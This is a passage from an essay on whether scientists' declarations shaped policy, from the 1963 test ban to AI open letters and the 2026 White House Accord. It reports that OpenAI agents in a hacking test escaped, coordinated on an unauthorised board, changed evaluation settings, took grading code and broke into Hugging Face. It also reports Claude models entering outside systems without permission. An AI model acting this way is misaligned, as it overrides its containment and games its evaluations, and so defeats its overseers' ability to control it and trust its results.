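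The American government's private papers are full of worries about rivals, as we would expect if it acted for its own reasons. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued that the country would face more risk without a treaty than with one. As early as March 1958, State Department analysts thought that Moscow saw a test ban as a way to keep other countries from getting the bomb without giving up much itself.

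This explains why both leaders wanted a test ban, but not why they accepted a partial one. Macmillan had warned in 1959 that allowing any tests would leave a loophole for countries that wanted the bomb. Some of Kennedy's advisers doubted that the treaty would do much to stop the spread of nuclear weapons but thought it "worth a try". China exploded its first bomb fourteen months after the treaty was signed.

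Another sceptical argument, that the two powers had finished the tests they needed, is only partly true. Bethe's study had suggested in 1958 that the United States could safely stop testing, and both countries had since tested at a record rate. But in April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff still argued that the United States could stay ahead "only through an energetic test program in all environments". Soviet military leaders may have been more satisfied, but there is little direct evidence of what they thought.

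Scientists' refusal to do weapons work seems to have made no difference. If it had, the laboratories should have been short of people or fallen behind, but they supported the heaviest testing in history in 1962, and Teller kept lobbying for more.

### Why underground testing survived

The governments left underground tests out of the treaty because they could not agree on how to verify a ban on them. Khrushchev would accept no more than three inspections, and Kennedy could hardly have got a treaty with so few through the Senate. A ban on the other tests needed no inspections.

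The exception also won over people who wanted new weapons. The Joint Chiefs, whose opposition would probably have defeated the treaty in the Senate, approved it on conditions that included continued testing. The Senate then ratified it by 80 votes to 19. According to the IAEA, Kennedy told Americans that the treaty would reduce tension and the danger of fallout, and would be a step towards limiting the arms race and the spread of nuclear weapons.

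Macmillan had wanted a ban on every kind of test, and in 1959 he urged Eisenhower to take risks for one. An article published by the United Nations describes the partial treaty as the failure of his government's larger hopes. At Dubrovnik in September 1963, Pugwash scientists proposed a joint American, Soviet and British programme to exchange records of earthquakes and explosions, so that a later treaty could also cover underground tests. The group preferred private talks, but according to Pugwash (1963), it also urged scientists to use every opportunity to influence public opinion so that all countries would join the existing treaty.

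*From Activism to Apathy* describes enthusiastic American support for the treaty, followed by some fifteen years in which few people paid much attention to nuclear weapons. The governments had granted the part of the demand that dealt with the most visible harm. They could accept the military limits this imposed, and they could check each other's compliance from outside each other's territory.

### How much each cause explains

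| Cause | When governments acted | What the treaty covered | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public alarm about fallout | Much of the American decision to stop in 1958, but little of the choice of 1963 | A large part of the reason it ended atmospheric tests | Fairly high for the United States, low for the Soviet Union |
| Dispute over inspections | Much of the delay after 1958 | Most of the reason it allowed underground tests | High |
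| Military wish to keep testing | Some of the delay, and the end of the moratorium in 1961 | Some of the reason it allowed underground tests | Fairly high |
| Cuban missile crisis and fears about China and West Germany | Probably much of the reason agreement came in 1963 | Little | Moderate, because Khrushchev's motives are uncertain |
| Official scientific advice | Helped Eisenhower to accept the moratorium | Showed which tests countries could detect | Fairly high |
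| Pugwash | May have helped to revive talks in late 1962 | Almost nothing | Moderate |
| Refusal of weapons work | No visible effect | No visible effect | Fairly high |

Scientists' public declarations could have contributed mainly by adding to public alarm, and we cannot separate their effect from that of the Bravo test using the records. Pauling's petition probably helped, given Wiesner's testimony. The Manifesto's contribution is more doubtful, except that it led to Pugwash. Without either declaration, fallout would still have frightened people, and Eisenhower would probably still have wanted a way to stop testing. The moratorium might have come somewhat later, but the treaty would probably still have waited until Khrushchev was willing to exclude underground tests.

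## Statements by AI scientists outside the companies

In 2015, AI researchers called for a ban on weapons that choose their own targets. Like Linus Pauling's petition against nuclear tests, their appeal asked for a specific measure that governments were already discussing. Academics and campaign groups have since organised appeals about AI as a whole, and company executives have signed some of them.

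### The 2015 letter against autonomous weapons

On 28 July 2015, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, researchers released an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The ban would cover armed quadcopters that search on their own for people who fit a description, but not drones whose pilots choose every target. The signatories thought such weapons were feasible "within years, not decades", and expected them to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" because they would be cheap and need no rare materials.

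Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers among the signatories at the launch. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who helped to launch the letter, puts the eventual number at 4,667 in his essay *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology). Demis Hassabis and 21 of his colleagues at DeepMind signed, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015). Elon Musk signed too. Signing the letter did not commit anyone to refuse military work, and Google, which owns DeepMind, and Musk's company xAI now both supply the Pentagon.

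The philosopher Peter Asaro, who campaigns against these weapons, welcomed the letter. In *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, he pointed out that Einstein's appeal had come ten years after Hiroshima. The AI researchers were trying to act before armies came to depend on the weapons.

Diplomats had already been discussing the subject for more than a year in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons which cause excessive suffering or can't be aimed at soldiers alone. Human Rights Watch and other groups had launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, find "near unanimity among governments" that campaigners got the issue onto the UN's arms control agenda, so the letter can't be credited with that. Toby Walsh, one of the letter's organisers,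 told Communications of the ACM (2015) that it was meant to "help move the UN talks along".

Scientists could add a credible estimate of how soon autonomous weapons would arrive. Stuart Russell recalls that Human Rights Watch and a group of 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners put them 20 to 30 years away, while his colleagues in robotics said 18 months at most. Governments can easily put off a problem that is decades away. In April 2015, Russell told diplomats in Geneva that all the components already existed.

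He also appealed to their self-interest. Like Matthew Meselson on germ weapons, he argued that perfecting a cheap weapon would help weaker countries and terrorists. The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela liked this argument, but the Americans and British did not. He suspects they cared more about keeping their military superiority.

The letter also did not settle how soon autonomous weapons would be feasible. In November 2017 the Russian ambassador angrily asked Stuart Russell why they were discussing science fiction, since such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Earlier that year a Turkish manufacturer had unveiled the Kargu, an armed drone. According to a UN report, Kargus autonomously hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. The researchers had been right about feasibility, but this gained them very little support from the governments whose consent they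 needed.

### Eleven more years of talks in Geneva

| Date | States asking for binding rules | What the Geneva talks decided |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 14 wanted a ban | To set up a formal group of government experts |
| December 2021 | About 30 wanted a ban | To continue discussions |
| November 2026 | 98 wanted a legally binding instrument | To draft an instrument by 2028, which may or may not be binding |

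The figures overstate the growth in support, because a legally binding instrument could be much weaker than a ban. The figures come from Sauer's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (2016), Stuart Russell's essay and Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

The letter may have contributed to the 2016 decision to replace informal meetings with a standing group. It had received a great deal of press coverage, and Sauer mentions it in the first sentence of an article urging governments to take that step. But the issue had been rising on the UN's agenda since 2013, and campaigners were briefing and lobbying diplomats throughout. Rosert and Sauer describe open letters as one part of that work, and report that states, especially in the Global South, routinely acknowledge the campaign's influence in official statements. There seem to be no similar acknowledgements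 of the letter's influence.

The American position changed little in these years. Since 2012 a Pentagon directive had required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, without defining "appropriate". In March 2016 the deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, said the United States would not let a machine decide to kill, but might have to reconsider if a rival did. Neither statement shows a concession to the letter, since the directive was three years older and Work's reservation left the Pentagon free to change its mind. AI and robotics were by then central to American military planning.

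A conference in December 2021 could have started treaty negotiations. Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021) reports that countries agreed only to keep talking. The United States had proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead of a treaty.

Support kept growing outside the Geneva talks. According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), 156 states voted that autumn for a UN resolution urging the Geneva group to finish its work with a view to negotiations, and 42 said they were ready to start them. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reports that in the summer of 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the head of the Red Cross renewed their call for binding rules "with even greater urgency".

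The November 2026 talks ran until 4:30 a.m. on Saturday the 21st. All 128 countries in the convention have to agree, so any one can block a decision. The Next Web's *UN talks fail to agree rules for ‘killer robots’* (2026) reports that Russia held up formal negotiations all week. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. EU diplomats named Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel as other opponents of binding rules. The countries eventually agreed that experts would "elaborate" an instrument and report back in 2028. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explains that the instrument's rules could be legally binding or optional. The Red Cross, which had wanted binding rules within a year, said it regretted the outcome.

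A large majority of states now say they want rules, and they have agreed to start drafting some, but the states that lead in military technology have not visibly changed what they build. The Pentagon began setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command the month before the conference.

The same convention banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies had deployed them widely. The campaign against them was less organised than the one against autonomous weapons, as Rosert and Sauer note, and no letter from thousands of researchers supported it. But blinding lasers had limited military value, and the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1989 not to use lasers in dangerous ways. This fits the sceptical view that governments give up weapons they can do without.

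Autonomous weapons are also hard to define and even harder to verify. Autonomy is a function that software can add to almost any weapon, so an inspector looking at a drone could not tell whether it chooses its own targets. Sauer points out that switching to full autonomy may only require flipping a software switch. Verification problems also kept underground tests out of the 1963 treaty, and they are worse for autonomous weapons.

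In late 2019 a small group of supporters and opponents of a ban met at the Boston house of Max Tegmark, a physicist who had helped organise the letter. They discussed banning only the smallest anti-personnel weapons by setting a minimum weight and explosive charge. That would rule out swarms of cheap drones for killing people, while the major powers could keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft. The test ban of 1963 was a similar bargain. Stuart Russell thinks a limited ban would be better than nothing, but that it would mean accepting that machines may decide whom to kill.

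The talks would probably have gone much the same way without the letter. The letter gave the campaign publicity and technical authority at a useful moment, and the formal group may have started sooner because of it.

### Two statements in 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group that had helped to organise the 2015 letter, published another open letter. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Stuart Russell, Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI.

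No company announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5, but he didn't present this as a response to the letter, which he thought lacked technical detail. Musk had founded xAI, a competitor, in March, the same month as the letter. A laboratory that stopped alone would have fallen behind the others, and the signatories could not make them all stop together.

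The clearest official response came from a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI law. In April they asked President Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to convene a world summit on AI. They cited the letter but disagreed with its more alarming statements.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely. The statement required nothing of the companies, so their leaders could sign it without changing their plans.

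The British government's language changed quickly that spring. On 29 March it had published a policy paper that promised a "pro-innovation" approach and no new AI law for the time being. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of the same three companies, and the official account of the meeting mentioned "existential threats". Sunak responded to the extinction statement by assuring people the government was looking at the issue carefully, and a week later he announced a summit on AI safety. Von der Leyen quoted the statement to the European Parliament in September, and Sunak quoted it in a speech on 26 October, days before the summit opened.

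The two quotations are unusually direct evidence that a declaration affected what officials said. But the meeting of 24 May shows the change had started before the statement. By then ChatGPT had been out for six months, GPT-4 had impressed and worried many people, and Hinton's warnings were in the news. The statement gave leaders an authority to cite for a concern they had already begun to express.

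At the summit in November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that the most advanced AI could cause "catastrophic" harm, but none agreed to limit its development. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test AI models, and on 30 October Biden ordered companies to report the results of safety tests on their largest models. But Britain had announced funding for its institute's predecessor in April, before the extinction statement, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The 2023 statements may have made these measures easier to justify, but they did not bring about the pause, the only specific measure that either set of signatories had requested.

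### From a prohibition to an oversight body

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The signatories would lift the prohibition only with broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety reported over 50,000 signatures in the first days, including those of five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and political figures from the left and right. The Future of Life Institute's *All Open Letters* now gives the total as 134,015. That is large for a statement about AI, but far smaller than the number claimed for the Stockholm Appeal in 1950, which did not move Western governments.

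No country has adopted such a prohibition. The closest official statements came eleven months later, at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. Twenty-two countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*). Guterres called for "responsible pacing", meaning deliberately limiting how fast the most advanced AI is developed. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

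Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute and has an interest in presenting that week as a groundswell. Even by his account, though, a break-in that July had alarmed the delegates. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a UN-backed scientific panel cited the incident when it warned that safeguards were "unravelling". As with the Bravo test, an accident got the attention of people who had never read a declaration, and it explains the timing of the response much better than a statement from the previous October.

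The Rome Declaration of July 2026 is the most closely connected to the declarations of the 1950s. Pugwash helped to organise the conference that produced it, held on the grounds of the Pope's summer residence (Pugwash, *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War*, 2026). *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) counts more than 200 participants, including experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Over a dozen Nobel laureates signed the text in Rome on 16 July (Diaz-Maurin, *AI for peace*, 2026).

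*Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), from the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, closes with the Russell–Einstein Manifesto's appeal to "remember your humanity, and forget the rest". Its many demands include the elimination of nuclear weapons within an agreed time. On AI, the participants wanted governments and companies to develop shared methods of verification that would make a coordinated slowdown possible. They also opposed letting AI systems improve themselves fully automatically unless people could monitor and halt them. Two weeks later, employees of AI companies made a related request in their own letter.

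The most concrete demand in Rome was that no automated system should ever make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of that decision, so the declaration did not prompt either country's commitment. The participants also wanted a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command systems. Karen Hallberg, the president of Pugwash, told Dumont (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity*, that she was also worried about algorithms that interpret satellite images or military situations for commanders. A rule that only requires a human to make the final decision would still let a general rely on a faulty analysis. There is no sign so far that governments have begun negotiating the treaty.

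In October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, signed a more specific appeal. They proposed an international body that would set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a register of serious incidents, which would eventually become public. They wanted the organisations that test these systems to isolate them from outside networks until governments set up formal oversight. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists* (2026) reports that the signatories thought the companies' voluntary commitments were not enough. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, replied that the EU's AI Act could already deal with AI systems that escape control.

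A few weeks later, some governments took a small step towards what the appeal asked for. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the signatories promised to alert one another to serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Sharing alerts resembles the register that the scientists had asked for. However, the Hugging Face break-in had given governments an obvious reason to want such alerts, and preparations for the Paris Call may well have begun before the appeal.

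On 23 November Guterres called for countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). This is close to what the 400 scientists wanted, but a Secretary-General can't commit any state to it, and he was about to leave office. Two days earlier, the countries meeting in Geneva had rejected a one-year deadline for rules on autonomous weapons alone.

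### Did the statements shift public opinion?

Polls show that many people agree with the signatories, but not that the statements persuaded them. In April 2023, after the pause letter, YouGov found that 69% of American adults supported a six-month pause. Polling released with the superintelligence statement found that about two in three Americans thought superintelligence should not be created, at least until it was proven safe and controllable. The pollsters must have interviewed people before the statement came out, so it cannot have influenced their answers. Stuart Russell cites a poll in which 61% of adults across 28 countries opposed autonomous weapons, but it came years after the 2015 letter and cannot show what people thought before it.

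Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans how they feel about the growing use of AI. The share who felt more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and was still about half in 2024 and 2025. Both of the 2023 statements appeared during the rise, but GPT-4 was also released then, and tens of millions of people tried ChatGPT for the first time. The statements probably contributed to the rise, since newspapers around the world covered them, but Pew's figures can't show how much.

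An experiment can separate the effect of a warning from the effects of events around it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, randomly assigned news headlines to 10,800 people in online surveys. Headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk made people more concerned about catastrophe. Warnings like those of 2023 can therefore change people's views, at least right after they read them. It is unknown whether the concern lasts or affects how people vote.

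### Objections to the appeals

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and other critics of the superintelligence statement pointed out that enforcing a prohibition would be very difficult and that the statement did not explain how to do it. The writer Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. Similar doubts apply to the Rome Declaration, which does not define "reckless". Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, a think tank, called the declaration a useful starting point but said its value would depend on governments turning its principles into rules.

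The record gives some support to both sides. Anthony Eden could agree with the Manifesto's vague resolution without changing British policy. But making a demand specific is not enough. The pause letter specified a length of time and a threshold, and the appeal of October 2026 described a particular institution, yet neither demand has been met. Specific demands still help by making officials take a position. Virkkunen replied that existing European law is enough, so the scientists knew exactly which claim they had to rebut.

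Other critics think the signatories exaggerate the danger. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the October appeal and attributes the recent security incidents to engineering failures rather than to any existential risk. He may be right about the incidents, but that would not be a good reason to reject the proposal, because containment standards and a register of accidents are ordinary remedies for engineering failures. His objection is stronger against the extinction statement, because an AI system that breaks into another company's computers is still far from being able to wipe out humanity.

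Dramatic language can also backfire. Rosert and Sauer think the phrase "killer robots" attracts the press but makes the subject sound like science fiction, which lets opponents call the talks premature. Journalists kept illustrating the issue with pictures of the Terminator. In 2017 Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute made *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of tiny drones that kill selected people. It premiered at the Geneva meeting where the Russian ambassador complained about science fiction. Millions watched it, and its images began to replace those of the Terminator.

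Other critics agree that AI is dangerous but object that the appeals draw attention away from harm it is already doing. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers argued in March 2023 that the pause letter dwelt on hypothetical risks and ignored the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data and the concentration of power in a few companies. Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiment to test this kind of claim. People who read about AI catastrophe remained just as worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more than extinction did.

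The experiment doesn't fully answer the objection, because officials' time is more limited than survey respondents' capacity for worry. A minister who spends a month preparing a summit on catastrophic risk can't spend that month on biased hiring software. But a month after the British summit, European legislators agreed on the AI Act, which covers both. It restricts AI in hiring and policing and puts obligations on the developers of the most capable models.

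## A letter from AI company employees and Washington's answer

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter to the US government. Two months later President Trump and six companies signed a safety agreement at the White House. The agreement left out most of what the employees had requested. A break-in by AI agents, also in July, explains the agreement's contents better than the letter does.

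### A request for the means to slow down

The letter had 1,134 signatories when it appeared on 28 July, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. It had 1,224 a day later, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, and 1,324 by 2 August, according to the software developer Simon Willison. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, along with several of the company's other founders.

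*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned about automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train better AI systems. Each generation could then help build the next one faster, a process called recursive self-improvement. The leading companies believed they could be close to automating this research. The letter's signatories thought it was hard to predict how much progress would speed up, but they saw a real risk that AI would soon develop faster than people could understand or control it.

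The signatories asked only that Washington back work with other countries on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" this kind of research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) described the tools as something to have ready if a slowdown became necessary. People who thought AI was already moving too fast could therefore sign alongside people who disagreed, and a chief scientist could sign without changing the company's plans.

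The letter doesn't list the tools. They would presumably include ways to measure how much of a company's research is done by AI, and ways for outsiders to check that a company or country that promises to slow down does so. Test ban negotiators in the 1950s got stuck on a similar problem of verifying compliance.

The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. A company that delays its next model may lose customers to its rivals, and the delay removes only part of the danger because it doesn't make the rivals' models safer. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

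The employees appealed directly to the government, whereas the 2023 pause letter had asked the laboratories to stop, with governments stepping in only if they didn't. One of the employees, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before Washington got involved.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so the signatories were not defying their employers, unlike the Google and OpenAI staff who supported Anthropic against the Pentagon in February. On 29 July Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters on Capitol Hill that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the letter. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Altman had also talked with the White House about building the tools so the government could use them later if needed. These talks may have begun before the letter came out. They make its effect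 harder to judge, because a company head with that access can make the same request in private.

The industry was divided over the idea. Mark Zuckerberg's chief scientist at Meta had signed the letter, but on the day it came out Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, argued that giving many people access to "personal superintelligence" would prevent a handful of companies and governments from controlling the future. If that means letting people download the most capable models, it would make pacing harder, because nobody can recall a model once people have copies.

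### The break-in at Hugging Face

That July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents broke out of the test and hacked into Hugging Face. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test, rather than to steal the answers.

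OpenAI said that on 19 July five agents, building on other agents' work, ran commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. It called the break-in a "warning shot".

Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that nobody was hurt and there was little economic damage. He was more worried about a more capable group of agents behaving the same way. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over much of the internet by infecting computers and controlling them remotely. This forecast comes from the head of a competing company, but Amodei did not present the problem as OpenAI's alone. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta has disclosed an incident of its own.

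*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, private advice failed at OpenAI much as it had in Washington in 1945.

The letter does not mention the break-in. Its organisers must have collected more than a thousand names before 28 July, so they may have planned the letter before they knew what the agents had done. The Russell-Einstein Manifesto came 16 months after the accident, but the break-in and this letter came so close together that it is impossible to tell from the dates alone which one a government was responding to.

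But the letter's signatories were worried about the speed of AI research, while the break-in showed that companies could not reliably contain the agents they already had. Measures against hacking would therefore suggest that Washington was responding to the break-in, and measures to control the speed of research would suggest a response to the letter.

### August and September

Some members of Congress and state legislators publicly supported the letter. Their support encouraged the signatories, but it required very little of the legislators and did not commit the administration to anything.

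In August the administration followed with a framework for testing AI models but did not make it public. The framework may have had little to do with the letter, since the signatories referred to "work already underway to monitor frontier model releases".

Policy researchers responded more directly. On 5 August the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published tentative proposals for American rules in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). After reading the letter, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had spent most of a week working out how to pace AI development, which they interpreted as controlling when companies in a given country develop AI above a specified level of capability. They suggested starting with rules for American companies and extending them abroad later, whereas the signatories had asked for an international effort from the start.

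On the weekend of 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down now. He wrote that two things had convinced him: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because it was helping to build its successors, and the agents had broken into Hugging Face. He took his title from the letter but did not name the letter as a reason for changing his mind.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

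Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that competition was making AI more dangerous but questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, particularly when Amodei's company was winning the race.

The companies could not simply agree among themselves to slow down. Competition law generally forbids deals between rivals to restrict what they produce, and a joint delay might count as one. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.

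Trump rejected a slowdown, and David Sacks, his adviser on AI, refused to offer the companies the relief from antitrust law that would have let them attempt one together. In his speech to the UN that month, Trump also rejected the kind of international effort the letter had called for.

### Would slowing down help China?

The administration had strong reasons to refuse. Roughly 40% of the American stock market depended on expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Companies and officials also feared that China would take the lead if the United States slowed alone.

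Lifland and colleagues thought American rules would also slow China down. Chinese companies can train their models on the output of American ones, a method called distillation, and can steal American models and algorithms. If American companies advanced more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to copy.

In October, Parrack (2026) argued instead, in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, that the government could limit the computing power companies spend on research and let them keep using the rest to serve customers. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. Parrack considers this lead to be worth several years, while the American lead in research is only a few months. The limit would therefore give up some of the research lead but preserve the larger lead in computing power.

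This argument is weaker if automated research speeds up progress as sharply as the signatories feared. A lead of a few months could then grow quickly, and giving it up would be a much bigger sacrifice. Unfortunately, a slowdown would also be most useful in that situation. Neither argument seems to have changed the administration's position.

### What the Accord contains

On 29 September Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here means artificial intelligence, not AI far beyond human ability. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says Trump had ordered the government that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

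*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of controls. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (how well the models do what people intend) during training and use, and make sure the models don't hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways. An internal team and an independent outside auditor should each check that these controls work. A committee of independent directors should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work on standards.

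The table sets these provisions against the parts of the letter's request.

| What the letter asked for | What the Accord contains |
|---|---|
| Support from the US government | Trump's signature, but no new legal duties |
| An international effort | Commitments by six American companies only |
| Technical and governance tools | Internal controls, outside auditors, board committees and regular meetings on standards |
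| The ability to pace AI deliberately | No limit on speed and no procedure for slowing down |
| A focus on automated AI research | A focus on cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into other systems |

The outside auditors come closest to what the signatories wanted. Companies that agreed to slow down together would need someone to check that each was keeping its promise, and Amodei had called outside evaluators the key to verifying any such commitment. But an auditor who reviews a company's controls may learn much less than an evaluator who works alongside its staff, and the Accord contains no promise about speed.

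Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". He also suggested a committee of about ten people to oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. But on the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

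The people involved disagreed about what they had committed to. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start" and that how to deal with the risks was "still under discussion". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and credited Trump's leadership.

On 3 December, Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so companies may have to choose their auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors will check. The new deadlines do not require the companies to slow down either.

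Outside the Accord, the White House took steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the move in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and wants the two countries to go on to coordinate on AI safety. The hotline is the closest thing so far to the international effort in the letter, but a country could report incidents through it without limiting its own research.

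### What Washington would have done without the letter

Washington would probably have done much the same after the break-in without the letter. The Accord covers models that hack into other systems, which the letter never mentioned, and that provision followed a series of such incidents at three of the companies that signed. Basu describes the whole agreement as Washington's response to AI safety failures. The letter's main concerns, automated research and the ability to slow it down, are missing from the Accord.

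Trump also had political reasons to act. Rugaber and colleagues report that the White House meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI, and that people in both parties were fighting the construction of data centres near their homes. The midterm elections were five weeks away. A voluntary agreement let Trump show concern about safety without slowing an industry he credited with economic growth.

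The break-in also prompted California's government to act. On 16 November the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The state could have made that case whether or not OpenAI's researchers had signed a letter about automated research.

The letter more plausibly changed how people talked about slowing AI down. In 2023 campaigners had called for a pause. After July 2026, Amodei, policy researchers and the UN Secretary-General all spoke of pacing, which sounds less drastic and lets a company keep working. Amodei insisted that pacing did not mean halting technical progress, and in November he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The new word may have made it easier for company heads to support a slowdown in public, but it did not persuade Trump.

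The letter could also have influenced the Accord indirectly, through Amodei's September essay, but the evidence for this is weak. The letter may have encouraged him to write the essay, which called for outside evaluators in every company. Two and a half weeks later, the Accord included outside auditors, and Amodei says that it "advocated similar steps". But he said he wrote the essay because of the acceleration of AI and the break-in, and outside auditing is an obvious remedy when companies have failed to control their own tests.

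The Accord, like the larger danger zone of 1954, may have been an easier concession, offering better controls to people who had asked for a way to slow down. If so, pressure from the companies' own employees may have made the administration more willing to offer something. The documents that could settle this are private. Historians know what Eisenhower said about world opinion when he was deciding whether to stop testing, but they don't yet have a comparable record of what Trump and his advisers said about the letter.

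It is also still early. An international system for verifying a slowdown would take more than four months to build even if Washington wanted one, and officials may return to the idea after another accident. But the signatories wanted the tools to exist before an emergency and thought AI research might be automated soon, so a response that came years later, as the test ban did, could be too late.

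### What the companies did themselves

Companies could do some of what the signatories wanted without waiting for the government. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, as Amodei promised in September. Altman said OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", although the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

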